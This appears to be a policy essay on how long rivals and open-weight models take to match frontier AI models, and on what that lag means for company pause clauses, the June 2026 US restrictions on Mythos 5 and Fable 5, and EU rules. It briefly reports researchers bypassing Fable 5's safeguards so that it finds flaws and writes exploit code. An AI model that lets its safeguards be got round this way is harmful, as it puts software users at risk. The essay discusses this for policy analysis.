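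Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

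People disagree about whether this broke an earlier commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically said it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression of a unilateral promise. A reader replied on the forum LessWrong that it would be odd to read "we will delay" as including the condition "unless other groups are not also delaying".

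### Whether such clauses invite a race

Critics object that these clauses let the least careful developer lower everyone's standards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. If several companies have similar policies, one careless release gives all of them a reason to relax their standards. Similarly, if a company commits to delay only while it has a lead, a competitor can end the delay by catching up. Every company also has a financial motive to decide that a rival's model is equivalent.

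OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival provides little assurance when the rival has published its weights, because almost any safeguard on a hosted service would count as more protective than refusals that users can strip out. The main constraint on OpenAI would then have to be the condition about overall risk, which depends on OpenAI's own judgment.

Defenders of the clauses can reasonably reply that once attackers can download an equivalent, a strict hold on the original may protect nobody and still burden legitimate users. A clause might even discourage a careless release, much as a shop's promise to match lower prices can discourage competitors from cutting theirs. A rival gains less by going first if it expects the leader to follow at once. This effect would be weak against a developer that publishes weights for reasons other than market share.

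Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies more broadly that good practice can also spread through competition. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

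In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses that admission to argue that a company that races ahead to set standards encourages others to race too, which is a poor bargain if the standards are inadequate. Mowshowitz adds that, by Amodei's own account, the method still works from second place. Amodei's evidence about recruitment is also one company's account of its own influence. It concerns practices that competitors could copy without giving up their position, whereas a long delay would require a much larger sacrifice.

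Anthropic's pause in November 2026 somewhat supports the reply, because the company delayed releases without waiting for competitors to do the same. Its policy allows this because the clauses about rivals do not prevent other pauses. But a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of what a company would do if a competitor were about to take its customers for a year.

A rival's model is a good reason to relax a restriction only if it gives the same attackers the same capability without effective safeguards. A private model or a service with strong filters does not meet that standard. A model that matches on biology is not a reason to relax restrictions on hacking. Companies could make a race less likely by writing these limits into their policies, publishing an equivalence test in advance, and letting an outside body decide when a model has passed it. Anthropic could also replace "significant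 lead" with a number of months.

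## Government decisions that depend on the lag

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Their potential benefit depended on how soon others would offer equivalent models, but officials published no estimate of that.

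### The restrictions of June 2026

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners had access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

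| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for selected US organisations, and OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a few partners |
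| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the restrictions, and access returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI's scheduled date for the public release of GPT-5.6 |

Anthropic switched the models off completely because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

Lutnick relied on two export-control powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get its product. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared such services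 in China, Russia or another country of concern would get the models. But Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful because Anthropic's users never receive the model itself; they send it requests over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The department could reply that foreign users might distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because export rules let a company give a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable form of a program,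 even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

The order applied "until further notice". In a letter to the Commerce Department on frontier model export controls (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what would have to happen before the department lifted it. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. These were the right questions about the lag, and the department should have been able to answer them before it acted.

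Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that more than 100 US institutions could use Mythos 5 again. The letter that ended the controls four days later reserved the department's right to reimpose them. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

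OpenAI restricted access in response to a request rather than an order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House had cleared the public launch after technical testing.

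### What eighteen days achieved

The lag was already over for the behaviour that Amazon reported, so keeping Fable 5 offline could not stop people from using another model to do the same thing. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

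A better argument for the government was that a narrow bypass may be an early sign of a broad one, which would have given the public Mythos 5's hacking skills. No open-weight model was known to have those skills in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI later found equal to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, became available for download 148 days after Mythos 5 came out. A restriction could therefore have protected people for months if the safeguards were failing. But nobody had found a broad bypass by the end of June, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

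Anthropic used the 18 days to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier made Fable 5 somewhat safer, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests and offers no protection against other models. Meanwhile, the Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, which they had been using for defence. They could presumably fall back on Mythos Preview, because the order covered only the two new models.

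Restricting one company also does little to delay the first equivalent from another. Suppose n other developers are working independently towards an equivalent, each at a constant rate that would take m months on average. If a government can stop r of them from releasing it, the average wait for the first release is

m ÷ (n − r).

If five developers each need 15 months on average to catch up, the average wait until the first one does is three months. Stopping one developer extends that wait to only 3.75 months, stopping three extends it to 7.5, and stopping four extends it to 15. These numbers are invented, and real developers learn from each other, but the example shows why a restriction adds most of its delay only when it covers nearly every developer. The US government can order American companies to wait, but the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

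A restriction on access might still slow those developers by making distillation harder. That is probably the best argument for a long restriction on a single company's model. The eighteen-day restriction was too short to make much difference, especially since Fable 5 then returned to users worldwide.

### A 30-day review that leaves out open models

The executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a more regular process. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. The order rules out any mandatory licence, but companies may still find it hard to refuse, because they know the government could restrict their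 models in other ways. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

The 30-day window was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14. The published order gives no reason for choosing 30 and does not mention how soon others might catch up.

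That omission matters because the review comes before the partners get the model, so it can use up time that defenders need. If an open-weight equivalent is five months away when the review starts, a 30-day review takes a fifth of the remaining time, and a 90-day review would have taken three-fifths. The loss is smaller if the review runs alongside the developer's own testing.

Officials settled the details in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the reviews would not cover open models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that only the companies at the White House meeting would see the framework. The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

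Exempting open models from testing is a mistake, even though there are reasons to exempt them from restrictions. A government that reviews only closed models may learn late that an open-weight equivalent has arrived. Testing before release also matters more for open models, because nobody can recall them. Restrictions are different because a voluntary American scheme cannot bind Moonshot or Z.ai, and holding back a weaker American model would mainly help its Chinese competitors.

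### Preventing spread or preparing for it

Toner argues that indefinitely preventing the spread of a dangerous capability is the wrong goal. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models need huge, easily noticed computing clusters, but the computing power needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. A government trying to contain that capability would therefore have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough garden became a suspect.

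Toner supports some delay. She values the current practice of keeping new models private for a while. She also thinks many supporters of nonproliferation really want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calling nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it will have few other defences. They prefer many separate defences, such as security testing for hospitals and schools, rewards for people who report flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

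Their best historical example is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because software makers know their own systems better than attackers do. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer finds a crash, while Mythos Preview could also write the attack, and the maintainers of open-source software could not keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported.

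Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a government intervention is extraordinary, and so needs a stronger justification, if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal process of government. The June order did all three. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, and said no such review was required. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could help by giving defenders more time.

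One estimate is that restrictions can delay diffusion by a few months at most. The record of open-weight lags suggests a somewhat longer delay in many cases, but the conclusion that restrictions provide little time holds up fairly well, because even a year is short for repairing hospitals' computer systems.

The opposing case is strongest where no defence can be ready in time. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that a few weeks' notice may have been enough for companies that could patch their own software. Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take far longer, and complete protection against pathogens is nearly impossible. If one attack could kill millions, a policy that only gives everyone nine months to prepare may be inadequate. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drew that conclusion in a paper that Toner was answering. They proposed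 three measures with no planned end: tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into models.

An international limit on training could work better than any restriction on release, because nobody can copy or steal a model that does not exist. It would be a frontier target in Toner's sense, and she thinks chip controls and checks on a US-China agreement are more realistic for that purpose. The limit would still wear out unless governments tightened it. Suppose a dangerous model costs C to train, the agreement bans training runs that cost more than K, and the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor of f each year. Developers can then train the model legally after

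ln(C ÷ K) ÷ ln(f) years.

A $100 million limit holds for about 2.1 years against a model that costs $1 billion if costs fall to a third each year, and for about 1.3 years if they fall to a sixth. Both periods are longer than most open-weight lags, and a limit that also slowed research would last longer. But a limit would require the agreement of several governments, inspections and a response to cheating. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear nonproliferation needed decades of diplomacy even with a scarce physical material to control.

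The best policy therefore depends on how long the defence takes. For software flaws, a short delay with generous help for repairs is better than a long ban. For biological weapons, governments should start preparing before any model has the capability, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins also recommend. If preparation could not reduce the danger enough, only limits on training, of the three options, would address it, and governments would need to agree on them before any such model existed.

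### European rules that compare models

The EU's voluntary code already makes some duties depend on how capable other models are. In its Safety & Security Chapter, developers promise to protect their models' weights from theft. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

This duty closely follows the **open-weight lag**. Stealing a model gains an attacker little when a better one is free, so the exemption is reasonable in principle. But it refers to a model's capabilities in general, and a closed model could fall behind open ones on most tasks while still being better at hacking or virology, where theft would do the most harm. The Commission could fix this by requiring a comparison for each dangerous capability.

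The code also lets a developer do less work, for example by skipping outside evaluation, when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A competitor's model needs more than public availability to serve as the reference. It must have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have passed a full risk assessment, the developer must know enough about it to compare the two models, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Under these conditions, one careless release can't lower everyone's standards as easily as it could under OpenAI's policy on rivals' safeguards.

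The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not require the Commission to forecast the lag or set an end date when making such a request.

### What a regulator would need

A regulator needs to measure the lag itself, separately for each dangerous capability. It can also measure the **rival lag** by testing several companies' unreleased models, which outsiders can seldom do. In June 2026, US officials had seen both Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models before release, so they could judge better than anyone else whether restricting one would matter.

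Each restriction should also come with a forecast and an expiry date. A regulator might restrict a hacking model for 60 days and publish the probability that an open-weight equivalent will pass a named test in that time. To renew the restriction, it would have to publish a new forecast and report what defenders had finished. Some details of the test may have to remain secret, but a court or legislative committee could check them. The United States has a partial precedent in 0Y521, a temporary export-control category that Mayer Brown suggests for AI models. The government has to publish these controls, which normally last a year unless it extends them. A public rule with an end date is far better than a private letter without one, though a year is too long for most AI models.

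Predictable rules would also help the regulator learn about dangers early. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a company may hesitate to report a dangerous capability if the likely result is a sudden ban. Defenders would then lose part of their preparation time.

When an equivalent appears, the regulator should immediately review whether the restricted model still gives attackers something extra, and lift the restriction if it doesn't. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for rating bypasses, which includes a similar comparison. One of its four criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond what existing tools can do. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The bypass that led to the June order would have scored low on the first criterion, since Kimi K2.7 could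 do the same.

Finally, the regulator needs a defensive programme funded for the same period. The June order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reported software flaws and help distribute patches. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These measures are sensible, but the order provided no new money. It only directed officials to look for existing grants that could support tools for finding flaws, while the bottleneck in Project Glasswing was repairing them. To clear November's backlog in six months, maintainers would need to patch about 24 flaws a day instead of three, even if no new reports arrived.

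The British and American institutes already do the measuring, but neither has the power to restrict a model.

| What is needed | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Lag measurements | Yes, for hacking across several open-weight models | Yes, for individual models such as GLM-5.2 |
| A forecast for each restriction | None published for the June restrictions | None published for the June restrictions |
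| An expiry date | Outside its powers | Outside its powers, and Commerce set none |
| Review when an equivalent appears | Its tests can detect one, but no formal review follows | The same |
| A defensive programme for the same period | Not tied to its lag measurements | A separate clearinghouse, with no link to the lag |

Kessler told Congress that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed such risks. CAISI could therefore publish a lag forecast with any future restriction without a new law. It would need more staff and better tests of open-weight models, including tests of models with their safeguards removed. Adding an expiry date would be simpler, since Lutnick could have written one into the June order.
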